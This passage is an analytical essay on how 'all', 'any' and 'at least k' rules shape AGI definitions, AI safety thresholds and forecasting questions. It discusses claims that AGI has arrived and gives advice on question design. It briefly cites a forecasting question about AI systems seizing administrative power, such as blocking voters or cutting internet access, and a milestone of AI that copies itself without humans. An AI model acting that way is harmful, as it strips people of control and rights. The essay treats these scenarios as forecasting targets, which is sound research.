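Timing is another reason. A different commenter argued that an alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond, so it has to go off before AI has every ability that people worry about. A missing test is therefore more serious here than in a forecasting question. If a model is dangerous only in cybersecurity and nobody tests that area, good tests in the other two areas won't reveal the problem.

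The same rule is a misleading sign of general ability. A Critical rating in cybersecurity means that OpenAI considers one kind of ability extremely dangerous, and a specialised program could in principle earn the rating too. In September 2026, Astra was at the highest level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale but, by Marcus's count, had met none of the ten items on his list with Brundage. These assessments could both be correct because they measure different things.

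### Do "any" rules trigger too often?

False alarms become more likely as a framework tracks more dangers, just as false passes become more likely when an "any" question covers more abilities. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each independent test, three tests give a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and twelve give 46%. Applying safeguards as a precaution adds more false alarms. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

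These alarms have drawbacks. Safeguards can block legitimate work, as they may have done on GDPx, and people may stop paying attention if warnings repeatedly turn out to be unnecessary.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to apply safeguards needlessly. If it is 50 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%, even though most alarms near that cutoff will be false. The cutoff should be higher if safeguards are very expensive or the possible harm is modest.

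Requiring two dangerous abilities instead of one would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a model with a single very dangerous ability. A better remedy is to require two positive tests for the same ability before taking the most expensive measures. If the tests are independent, this cuts a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but it also lowers a 90% detection rate for real dangers to 81%. A developer could reduce that loss by applying cheap safeguards after one positive result and expensive ones only after two.

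## How "human-level AI" split into many milestones

The people behind these bets and safety thresholds had to write their own lists because "human-level AI" no longer refers to one milestone. For decades the phrase was good enough because AI was so far from meeting any definition that nobody needed to choose one.

Jasmine Sun traces the history in *agi (disambiguation)*. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term AGI in 2002, partly because Goertzel needed a book title and partly to distinguish their goal from "narrow" programs that each did one thing. Goertzel wanted an AI that understood and controlled itself to a reasonable degree, solved a variety of complex problems, and learned to solve new ones. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. These two standards have little in common, but every program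 that existed at the time, such as one that could only play backgammon, fell far short of both.

Toner argues that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to a high schooler to a PhD graduate, it could have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the differences between them might never have mattered. Because progress has been jagged, she expects "big gaps between when different definitions of AGI are fulfilled".

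She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term was useful for indicating a general direction. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can use the word and imagine completely different machines. She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, because the original ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

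### Four claims that AGI had arrived

In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote of OpenAI's o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously". His post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), doesn't define AGI but suggests that he knows it when he sees it. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that o3 easily beat people on a vast array of topics. He conceded that quite simple questions could trick it, and didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI. His standard seems closest to requiring most abilities, although he never stated a rule.

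Gary Marcus replied in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that AGI classically means, roughly, AI that can do anything cognitive a human can. Under that "all" rule, one clear failure refutes a claim that a model is AGI, and Marcus cited a test in which o3 added fairly large numbers correctly only about 87% of the time. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argues by the same logic that a model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, though a later model that can play it might not be AGI either.

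Cowen had already accepted that o3 failed at some easy tasks, so more examples were unlikely to change his mind. He and Marcus disagree about how language models work, but this argument was mostly about how many failures a system can have and still count as AGI.

In December 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. One of her examples was that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

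One failed business can't refute a claim about "most" work. Cotra's stronger point is that AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which makes them less successful at long, open-ended projects. If most valuable work involves such projects, Ball was wrong by his own chosen definition. They disagreed about what the system could do, which measurements of paid work could in principle settle.

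In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. The four scholars think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we ask of people.

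They also argue that AGI can't require every cognitive task, because no individual person can do them all. This is a good objection to an "all" rule, but it creates a problem for their own starting definition. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin quotes that definition as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". If this covers every task that at least one person can do, no individual qualifies either. If it covers what a typical person can do, olympiad medals are largely irrelevant, and the models need testing on ordinary tasks.

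Another commenter there, Daniel Story, noticed that the scholars also shift from defining general intelligence by what humans can do to calling it biased to expect control of a body, which some human tasks involve.

Other replies reject counting tasks altogether. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that benchmark results, even across many tasks, aren't sufficient evidence because "general" has always meant dependable flexibility in unfamiliar situations. They also dispute how capable current models are, since they think these models lack persistent goals and rely heavily on people to set up and correct their work. Maudlin goes further, arguing that a large enough table of stored answers could respond correctly to anything typed at it and still have no intelligence. He therefore wouldn't accept any choice of k without knowing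 how a system produces its answers.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and notes that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because someone can call a chatbot generally intelligent without meaning that it has reached any particular milestone.

That same month, *AGI is here* (2026) made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, using a list of abilities its author would have named in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. Without pass marks, such a list is easy to satisfy, even if it looks strict. According to one comment on *AGI is here*, even a crisp definition can loosen when people find a few things that AI still can't do, decide that they aren't very important, and conclude that it meets the definition "for most purposes". This in effect replaces "all" with "most" without changing the definition's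 wording.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. The article also notes that OpenAI's definition requires a system to be capable across most economically valuable work and to do that work without a person directing each step. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Neither score measures the share of economically valuable work Astra can do, so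 the scores don't establish whether it meets OpenAI's definition.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no evidence or definition. Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition, which would fail even an "at least three" rule.

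According to R&D World, Huang had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, in the sense of an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. This definition is close to an "any" rule, because one impressive feat is enough. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

| Claim | Claimant's rule | Critics' rule | What they mainly disagree about |
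|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, o3 | Unstated, close to "most" | "All" cognitive tasks | The word |
| December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | "Most" valuable work | The same | The system |
| February 2026, leading language models | "Almost all" cognitive tasks, loosely applied | Dependability, or the right inner workings | Both |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | Unstated | A ten-point list | Unclear without the claimants' definition |

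### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones tested the effect of definitions more systematically, with a framework called DAF-AGI. He wrote a typical claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He then judged the claim under five families of definitions, grouped by what they count as an achievement, and under a sixth position, that no threshold should be set.

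| What counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | The claim's own wording | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labor | OpenAI's definition | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of levels | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | No, only "Emerging" |
| Matching the whole human profile | The ten-domain AGI score | No, because of weak memory |
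| Learning new skills efficiently | The ARC-AGI puzzles | No, the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% |
| Nothing, since no threshold is valid | The view that intelligence depends on values | No verdict |

The first and fourth rows are the most revealing because both can compare AI with well-educated adults. The claim requires AI to beat them on "many" tasks, while the ten-domain score requires it to match them in every domain. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim is persuasive partly because it uses a comparison that sounds demanding without requiring AI to match those adults in every domain. He concludes that people who make the claim should say which definition they are using and defend the choice, but not that the strict definitions are right.

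The exercise is seriously limited because a single author wrote the claim and chose, grouped and scored the definitions. He tried a second grouping and found the same split between definitions based on output and those based on the capacity behind it, but he designed that grouping too. He says the framework still needs independent raters.

The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2, so the fifth verdict might well be different today, although a competition entry isn't directly comparable with a commercial model. The fourth could change too if memory has improved. The finding that the verdict depends on the definition is likely to last, since the same systems received one "yes" and several "no"s.

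### Narrower milestones

One response is to replace the single threshold with several. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would need to answer questions about short passages of text, while a one-month AGI would need to carry out plans such as founding a startup. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

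This definition uses "most" twice, once for experts and once for tasks, and has no "all" requirement. The series works best if longer tasks are reliably harder, but METR found that this isn't true of questions about videos.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of stages that each cover more work than the last. Its "automated coder" can do all the coding at a company that develops AI. Later stages add all of the company's AI research, and then virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of the best human experts. Because the early stages require every ability within a small field, weakness in one essential kind of programming can delay them even though weakness in unrelated tasks, such as a robot doing laundry, can't.

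Toner recommends naming whichever milestone is supposed to change the world, and saying why. Her options include:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly building better AI
- AI that is as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else
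- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it

"Fully automated" is an "all" requirement, and the practical reason for it is that the last few percent of the work greatly affect how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 95% of research work instantly, but people must still do the other 5% at their old pace, one step after another. Research then goes at most 20 times as fast. If people's share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times, and if it falls to zero, people no longer set a limit. Even a 20-fold speed-up would be dramatic, though, and it could come long before the milestone.

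Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build data centres, and repair the power grid. Cotra thinks such systems might arrive within five years and probably will within ten.

Her milestone requires every ability on a list, including the physical work that many AGI definitions leave out. The supply chain determines which tasks belong on the list, so nobody has to argue about them. Robots must be able to replace a failed transformer, for example, because the data centres would eventually stop otherwise, but they don't need to fold laundry. The requirement applies to a whole population of AI systems, so specialised machines can share the work.

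| Milestone | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| t-AGI | Cognitive tasks of a given length | "Most" |
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | "All" |
| Fully automated AI research | AI research | "All" |
| AI as adaptable as people | One broad ability | No list |
| Self-sufficient AI | Everything AI needs to survive and multiply | "All", across many systems |

Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment. AI systems might be capable of running every power station, but the milestone would remain unmet while people still ran the stations. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains within a couple of years of being able to. But she also expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether they are irreplaceable, which could make the milestone hard to date.

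### Do interests explain the split?

One competing explanation to Toner's is that people redefine AGI to suit their own interests. Sun cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that could generate $100 billion in profits. Many people speculated that OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, because doing so would end Microsoft's right to use its technology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise say that weaker definitions appeared as commercial incentives grew.

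Commercial interests probably influence which definition a company prefers, but they don't explain all four claims. Cowen and the San Diego scholars don't run AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have had an obvious reason to promote the AGI label, yet days before Astra's launch he called it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The San Diego scholars even complain that commercial thinking sets the bar too high because it requires perfect reliability and instant learning.

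Choosing a convenient definition is also useful only when definitions give different verdicts. In 2002, no company's software met any serious definition of AGI. Progress since then has been uneven, so interested parties can now choose the definition that gives the verdict they want. Aguilera Briones suggests recording who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, and who can change the threshold later, without assuming that a definition is wrong because somebody benefits from it.

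### Did the term ever have one meaning?

The other competing explanation is that nothing split, because the term never had a single meaning. Goertzel asked for self-understanding, whereas Legg and Marcus Hutter soon afterwards defined intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, regardless of its internal workings. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. This early record makes it hard to accept Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that the original understanding stayed broadly stable for many years.

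The definitions differed from the start, as Toner's argument requires, but that alone can't explain when the disputes began. People held incompatible definitions for about twenty years without seriously disputing whether AGI existed. The disputes became common once AI could write legal briefs but still got sums wrong. Critics of claims that AGI has arrived keep pointing to this kind of gap, with examples such as addition, hangman, vending machines and memory.

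Toner's account is too simple in one respect, because the definitions would not all have been met at the same time even if every ability had improved at the same pace. If AI needed three years to get from the level of a typical adult to that of the best experts, a definition based on typical adults would be met three years before one based on the best experts. Definitions that require consciousness, or a particular way of thinking, might not be met at any level of performance. Unevenness adds to these gaps, and it probably accounts for most of the gap between definitions that differ mainly in whether they require all, most or any of the abilities.

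Four disputes are a small sample, and people noticed them because they were loud. But old differences in what people meant by the term, together with the new unevenness in AI abilities, explain the disputes better than either competing explanation does alone. Commercial interests were a secondary influence.

### The case for keeping one broad term

A vague word can still be useful. Sun compares AGI to a Schelling point, something people converge on without having to agree on the details. Goertzel's term helped researchers find one another and organise a field. Sun thinks treating AGI as all-or-nothing is misleading, but she expects to keep using the term as shorthand for a particular outlook. Toner accepts that love and justice are fuzzy concepts too, and that vagueness does no harm when a listener needs only a rough direction.

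Another argument is that generality matters in itself, however patchy the performance. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares current models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could run many kinds of program, which its predecessors couldn't. If language models are a similar turning point, a history of AI needs a word for it, and "automated coder" is too narrow. The comparison is a good reason to have a word for generality, but not to use the same word for human-level performance.

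The narrower milestones also leave gaps. For a teacher who wonders what school will be like in 2040, a loose term may be more useful than a precise one about chip factories or AI research. Toner suggests "superintelligence" as a broad word for AI far beyond today's. A commenter on her post already sees misleading definitions of that word too, so it may stay useful only while AI is still far from superintelligence.

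## How to write a compound AGI question

A forecasting question has to state its rule before anyone makes a forecast, though a loose term may be fine in general discussion. Metaculus tells question writers to define their terms, leave little room for discretion, and decide in advance how to treat edge cases. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. If the criteria are a list of four tests, "When will AI reach human level?" is too strong, and an accurate headline would be "When will one AI system pass all four of these tests?"

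Neither guide explains how to choose between "all", "any" and "at least k". The advice here on that choice, and any other advice without a named source, is inferred from the arithmetic and past questions in earlier sections.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

A question about the complete replacement of human work needs an "all" rule, or at least a minimum level in every area, because somebody still has to do whatever AI can't. The AGI definition that the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its surveys comes close to this. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but AI needs to reach the required level on only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The rule is "all" for occupations and "at least k" for tasks, so one odd task can't delay the whole milestone. But in an occupation with 20 such tasks, AI could meet the definition while failing at two, and a person would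 still have to do them. The definition is therefore better suited to asking when AI could do nearly all office work than to asking when offices could run without people.

A question meant as a warning needs an "any" rule, like the safety thresholds that a single dangerous ability can trigger. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question of this kind about AI systems taking over administrative power. It resolves Yes if any of several things happens in a country by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cutting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months. Every event on such a list should be alarming by itself, as these are, because a harmless one could also resolve the question Yes.

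To track progress, it is better to ask about each component separately or to count the components that AI has met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends watching several imperfect indicators instead of looking for one definitive measure.

### Separate questions and conditional forecasts

Metaculus' *What are some suggestions for questions to launch* proposes using a cluster of related questions when a single question can't capture something. For a compound milestone, the obvious cluster has one question for each component. Each question resolves when its ability arrives, so a slow component no longer hides progress on the others.

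A compound question should repeat the criteria of its linked questions in full, even though this makes for a lot of repeated text. A question that resolves "when the four linked questions have resolved" would be shorter, but the Metaculus checklist advises against depending on other questions, because readers can miss or misunderstand terms that are somewhere else.

It also needs its own forecast. Four separate forecasts don't determine the chance of "all", since that depends on how the abilities are linked. A conditional forecast for the component that will probably arrive last supplies much of the missing information:

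P(all four by 2030) = P(first three by 2030) × P(housework by 2030, given the first three)

A single "all" question can make forecasters who disagree look as if they agree. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that the three abilities other than housework arrive in time, and a 20% chance that housework does too if they do. Another gives 15% and 80%. Both get 12% for "all", but the first expects robots to be the obstacle, while the second doubts that the other three abilities will arrive in time.

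Conditional forecasts are harder to make, though. McCaslin and colleagues list them among the reasons their forecasting tasks were unusually difficult. They also can't be scored if the condition never comes true. A list of ten components would have ten versions of "everything except this one", so it makes sense to ask only about the one or two components most likely to lag.

### Choosing k and publishing the other dates

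The writer should fix k before the question opens, because anyone who chooses it later will know which abilities have already arrived. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens because changes can affect forecasts people have already submitted.

A writer who fixes k can still publish the dates for other values. With four components, the writer can easily list all four arrival dates in order. With twenty, the first, tenth and last would show most of the pattern. If the tenth and last dates are close together, the choice between "half" and "all" hardly matters, but if they are fifteen years apart, anyone who quotes a single date should say which one it is. The drawback is that the question no longer has one headline number, and people may quote whichever date they like.

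A question should also have an uncertain answer. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted thresholds, or removed parts of a question, when these made Yes or No too predictable. We would learn very little from an "any" question that is 99.8% likely to resolve Yes, as in the earlier example. But if the answer is too predictable, the pass marks or the deadline should be changed before k, since a different k can change what the question is about.

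The components must also test different abilities. If a list of five contains three mathematics exams, an office project and housework, a system could meet an "at least three" requirement with mathematics alone. The writer can merge the exams into one component, but must then decide how to combine their scores.

### An average with a minimum level

A compromise between an average and an "all" rule is to require an average of 100 and no score below 80. The invented profile with a score of 20 for chores would fail. If that score rose to 80, the system would pass, although it would still fail an "all" rule with a pass mark of 100. The combined rule is simpler to explain than a generalized mean, but the writer has to justify two numbers instead of one.

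A minimum also makes the result sensitive to noise. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system can get very different results when it repeats the same task. Suppose a system is really 5 points above the minimum in each of four areas, and the test errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The system has an 84% chance of clearing the minimum in any one area, but only a 50% chance in all four. Averaging four runs of each test halves the standard deviation and raises the chance of clearing all four to 91%, but costs four times as much as a single run.

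Another reason the criteria have to specify the number of runs is that a system that passes a test 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If developers may report their best attempt, each component has in effect an "any" rule, because one pass is enough to meet it.

### One system or several

A question about whether companies could automate a whole industry can let different systems share the work, because a company can buy more than one, but a question about whether AI has become general should require a single system to pass every test. This takes more testing, because testers have to put every leading system through every test instead of giving each test to the specialist system most likely to pass it.

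The writer also has to define "one system". It could mean one version of one product that a customer can buy, or it could mean a single trained model. The product definition is easier to check because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, as Burnell and colleagues note. But it would let a company qualify by putting four specialist models behind one login. Writers who want to rule that out need a stricter definition and some way to inspect the system.

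### Tests that stop working, and people who decide

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the best AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and many test items have leaked into training data. If each test has a 10% chance per year of becoming unusable, a given test has a 48% chance of still being usable after seven years, and four independent tests have only a 5% chance of all still being usable.

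Metaculus advises question writers to plan for the case where a source stops publishing. For a test of ability, the plan should name who writes the replacement and how they set the new pass mark. The median score of the people who take the test works better than a fixed 90%, because 90% may be much harder to get on the new test than on the old one. Any replacement rule gives somebody discretion, which Metaculus also advises limiting, but without a rule the question can become impossible to resolve.

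A question should state from the start who decides how it resolves. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or even as a "restaurant", and the two bettors needed an arbiter.

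Metaculus says that its administrators or an outside organisation should decide how a question resolves, not the question's author. It also advises against questions that depend on someone making a particular statement, because people under pressure choose vague words. The early version of the weakly general AI question gave its author a vote and could resolve through a developer's statement, so it would have trouble meeting this advice today.

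Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Nobody can test an AI system on four abilities in that time, so an independent laboratory would have to run the tests and publish a result that the administrator can look up. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to check the tasks and the results, and want the tasks kept private. This costs money, so a question that relies on free public scores may be the only affordable option.

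Settling the question by panel vote takes less work. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for the probability that more than half of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and then for the year, assuming this happens. The "more than half" wording matters because asking what share of the panel will agree can give a different number. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance that AGI will exist by some date. She expects 90% of the panel to say it exists if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. Her probability of a majority is then 5%, which matches her view, but the share she expects to agree is 14%, averaged over both cases.

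The institute ran into this problem itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario, and the institute later corrected the wording.

### Three imaginary systems

Before launching a compound question, the writer can apply its wording to three invented systems and see whether the verdicts make sense. This adapts an exercise in which McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers imagine false positives and false negatives. The pass mark is a score of 100.

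| System | Mathematics | Programming | Office project | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Jagged, with one gap | 180 | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Strong in one area only | 400 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Even | One gap | One strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "At least two" or "at least three" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "All" | Yes | No | No |
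| Average of 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of 100, minimum of 80 | Yes | No | No |

The writer should decide which verdicts are right before looking at the second table. If the question is about replacing people in all four kinds of work, the verdicts should be Yes, No, No. If it is about broad progress, Yes, Yes, No seems right. If it is meant as a warning, all three should be Yes, provided each ability is dangerous enough by itself.

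The third system passes under the plain average only because its mathematics score is so high. If that score were 300 instead of 400, the average would be 82.5 and the verdict would be No. A rule is probably a bad measure of generality if a narrow system can pass it by being strong enough in one ability.

It also helps to ask whether the right verdict would change if the second system were weak at programming instead of housework. For a question about office work it might, because missing programming skills could matter there and missing housework skills wouldn't. In that case, the list of abilities shouldn't include housework.

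These three systems can't distinguish "at least two" from "at least three". That requires a fourth system with two strengths and two gaps. The check also doesn't show whether anybody will run the tests.

### A question before and after

Here is an invented question with a typical "all" rule:

> When will AI reach human level? This question resolves on the date when AI can do exam mathematics, write short programs, run a week-long office project and do housework as well as a person.

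The wording doesn't specify which person, how many AI systems may share the list, or who checks. This version is meant to track progress while keeping the "all" date:

> **When will AI match experienced people at mathematics, programming, office work and housework, and when will one system match them at all four?** An AI system meets a component when its average score over three runs is at least the median score of a comparison group given the same tasks, tools and time limit. The mathematics test has 50 problems at the level of a school-leaving exam, and the comparison group is 100 final-year students. The programming test has 30 programs that take up to an hour each, and the comparison group is 100 working programmers. The office work test has 20 projects that take about 40 hours each, and three experienced office workers do each project separately. The housework test covers laundry, washing-up,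 tidying and a simple meal in ten unfamiliar homes, and the comparison group is 30 adults who do their own housework. A "system" is one version of a product that customers can buy, including its built-in tools and any robot body, and running it may cost at most five times as much as paying a person for the same work. Laboratory A, which takes no money from AI developers, writes the tasks, keeps them private, and tests the leading systems every January and July. Laboratory B takes over if A stops. If tasks leak or become outdated, the laboratory writes new ones for the same ability and sets the pass mark at the median of a new comparison group. If neither laboratory tests a component for 18 months, five experts named before launch decide by majority whether public evidence shows that a system would pass. A component's date is the day the laboratory or the experts publish the first pass, and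 later changes to the test don't undo it. Anything still unmet on 31 December 2045 resolves as "after 2045". Forecasters give a date for each component, the date when AI systems, taken together, have met any three, and the date when one system passes all four tests in the same round or the experts decide that one system would. They also forecast how many years housework will take after the other three, if those three arrive before 2030 and housework hasn't arrived by then; otherwise this forecast is annulled.

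The limit of five times the cost of human labour comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The Metaculus checklist recommends adjusting amounts of money for inflation in long-range questions, but this limit doesn't need adjusting because it is a ratio. The laboratories' names, the sample sizes and the dates are invented.

The rewrite is far longer and expensive. For the office projects alone, the comparison group has to work 2,400 hours (20 projects, three people, 40 hours each). At $50 an hour, that is $120,000 before anyone tests an AI system. Shorter projects would reduce the cost, but they would measure a different ability.

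Suppose a forecasting site opened the question in January 2024, and mathematics, programming and office work arrived in 2025 and housework in 2031. These dates are invented too. The table shows the result under different versions of the question.

| Version | At the end of 2025 | At the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Original "all", if systems may share the list | Not met | 2031 |
| "Any" | 2025 | 2025 |
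| "At least two" or "at least three" | 2025 | 2025 |
| A question for each component | Three met, housework missing | 2025, 2025, 2025 and 2031 |
| One system, all four | Not met | 2031 at the earliest |
| Average of 100, minimum of 80 | Not met if housework is below 80 | 2031 or earlier |
| Housework after the other three | Condition met | About six years |

From 2026 to 2030, the original question would remain unresolved, just as it would if AI had made no progress on any of the four abilities. The "any" version would already have resolved by the end of 2025, so nothing later could affect it. Only the component questions and the conditional forecast would show both the early arrivals and the six-year wait.

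### Objections

The first complaint about a cluster, that each question gets fewer forecasters, is probably less serious than it sounds, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes and adding more people doesn't remove a shared mistake. Suppose 700 people would have answered the original question, and they instead divide evenly among seven new ones, with 100 on each. If individual forecasts are typically off by 20 percentage points and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 700 forecasts is typically off by 9.0 points, the average of 100 by 9.1, and the average of ten by 10.6. On short-term yes/no questions on Metaculus, accuracy also improves more slowly after about ten forecasters, though larger crowds still seem to help.

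A more serious problem is the time people need to answer and write the questions. The experts in Murphy and colleagues' study spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so adding seven questions might mean dropping seven others or getting hastier answers. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people to write 75 questions, and now suggest writing only one or two per interview.

Their results also suggest that popular questions aren't necessarily useful. They measured how much eight forecasters expected each answer to change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The sample was tiny, and the forecasters were only predicting how their minds would change, but this is some reason to prefer a well-chosen question with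 100 forecasters to a convenient one with 700. If there is room for only two questions from the rewritten example, they should probably be the ones about the third arrival and the wait for housework.

A second objection is that k is arbitrary, which is true, but the list is arbitrary too, and requiring "all" abilities is also a choice of k. In the example, values of one, two and three all give 2025, so nobody needs to defend "two" against "three". Only the step from three to four changes the date, so people can focus on whether housework belongs on the list. When every step changes the date, the result depends on k, and the writer should expect people to dispute the choice.

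People also object that an index hides value judgements in its weights, and GPT-5's AGI score did depend heavily on how much memory counted. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that somebody decided that housework, for example, was unimportant. Publishing the component scores, and the index under at least one other set of weights, makes that decision visible. An "all" rule also involves value judgements, because failing any one item means missing the milestone, and somebody still has to decide which items to include.
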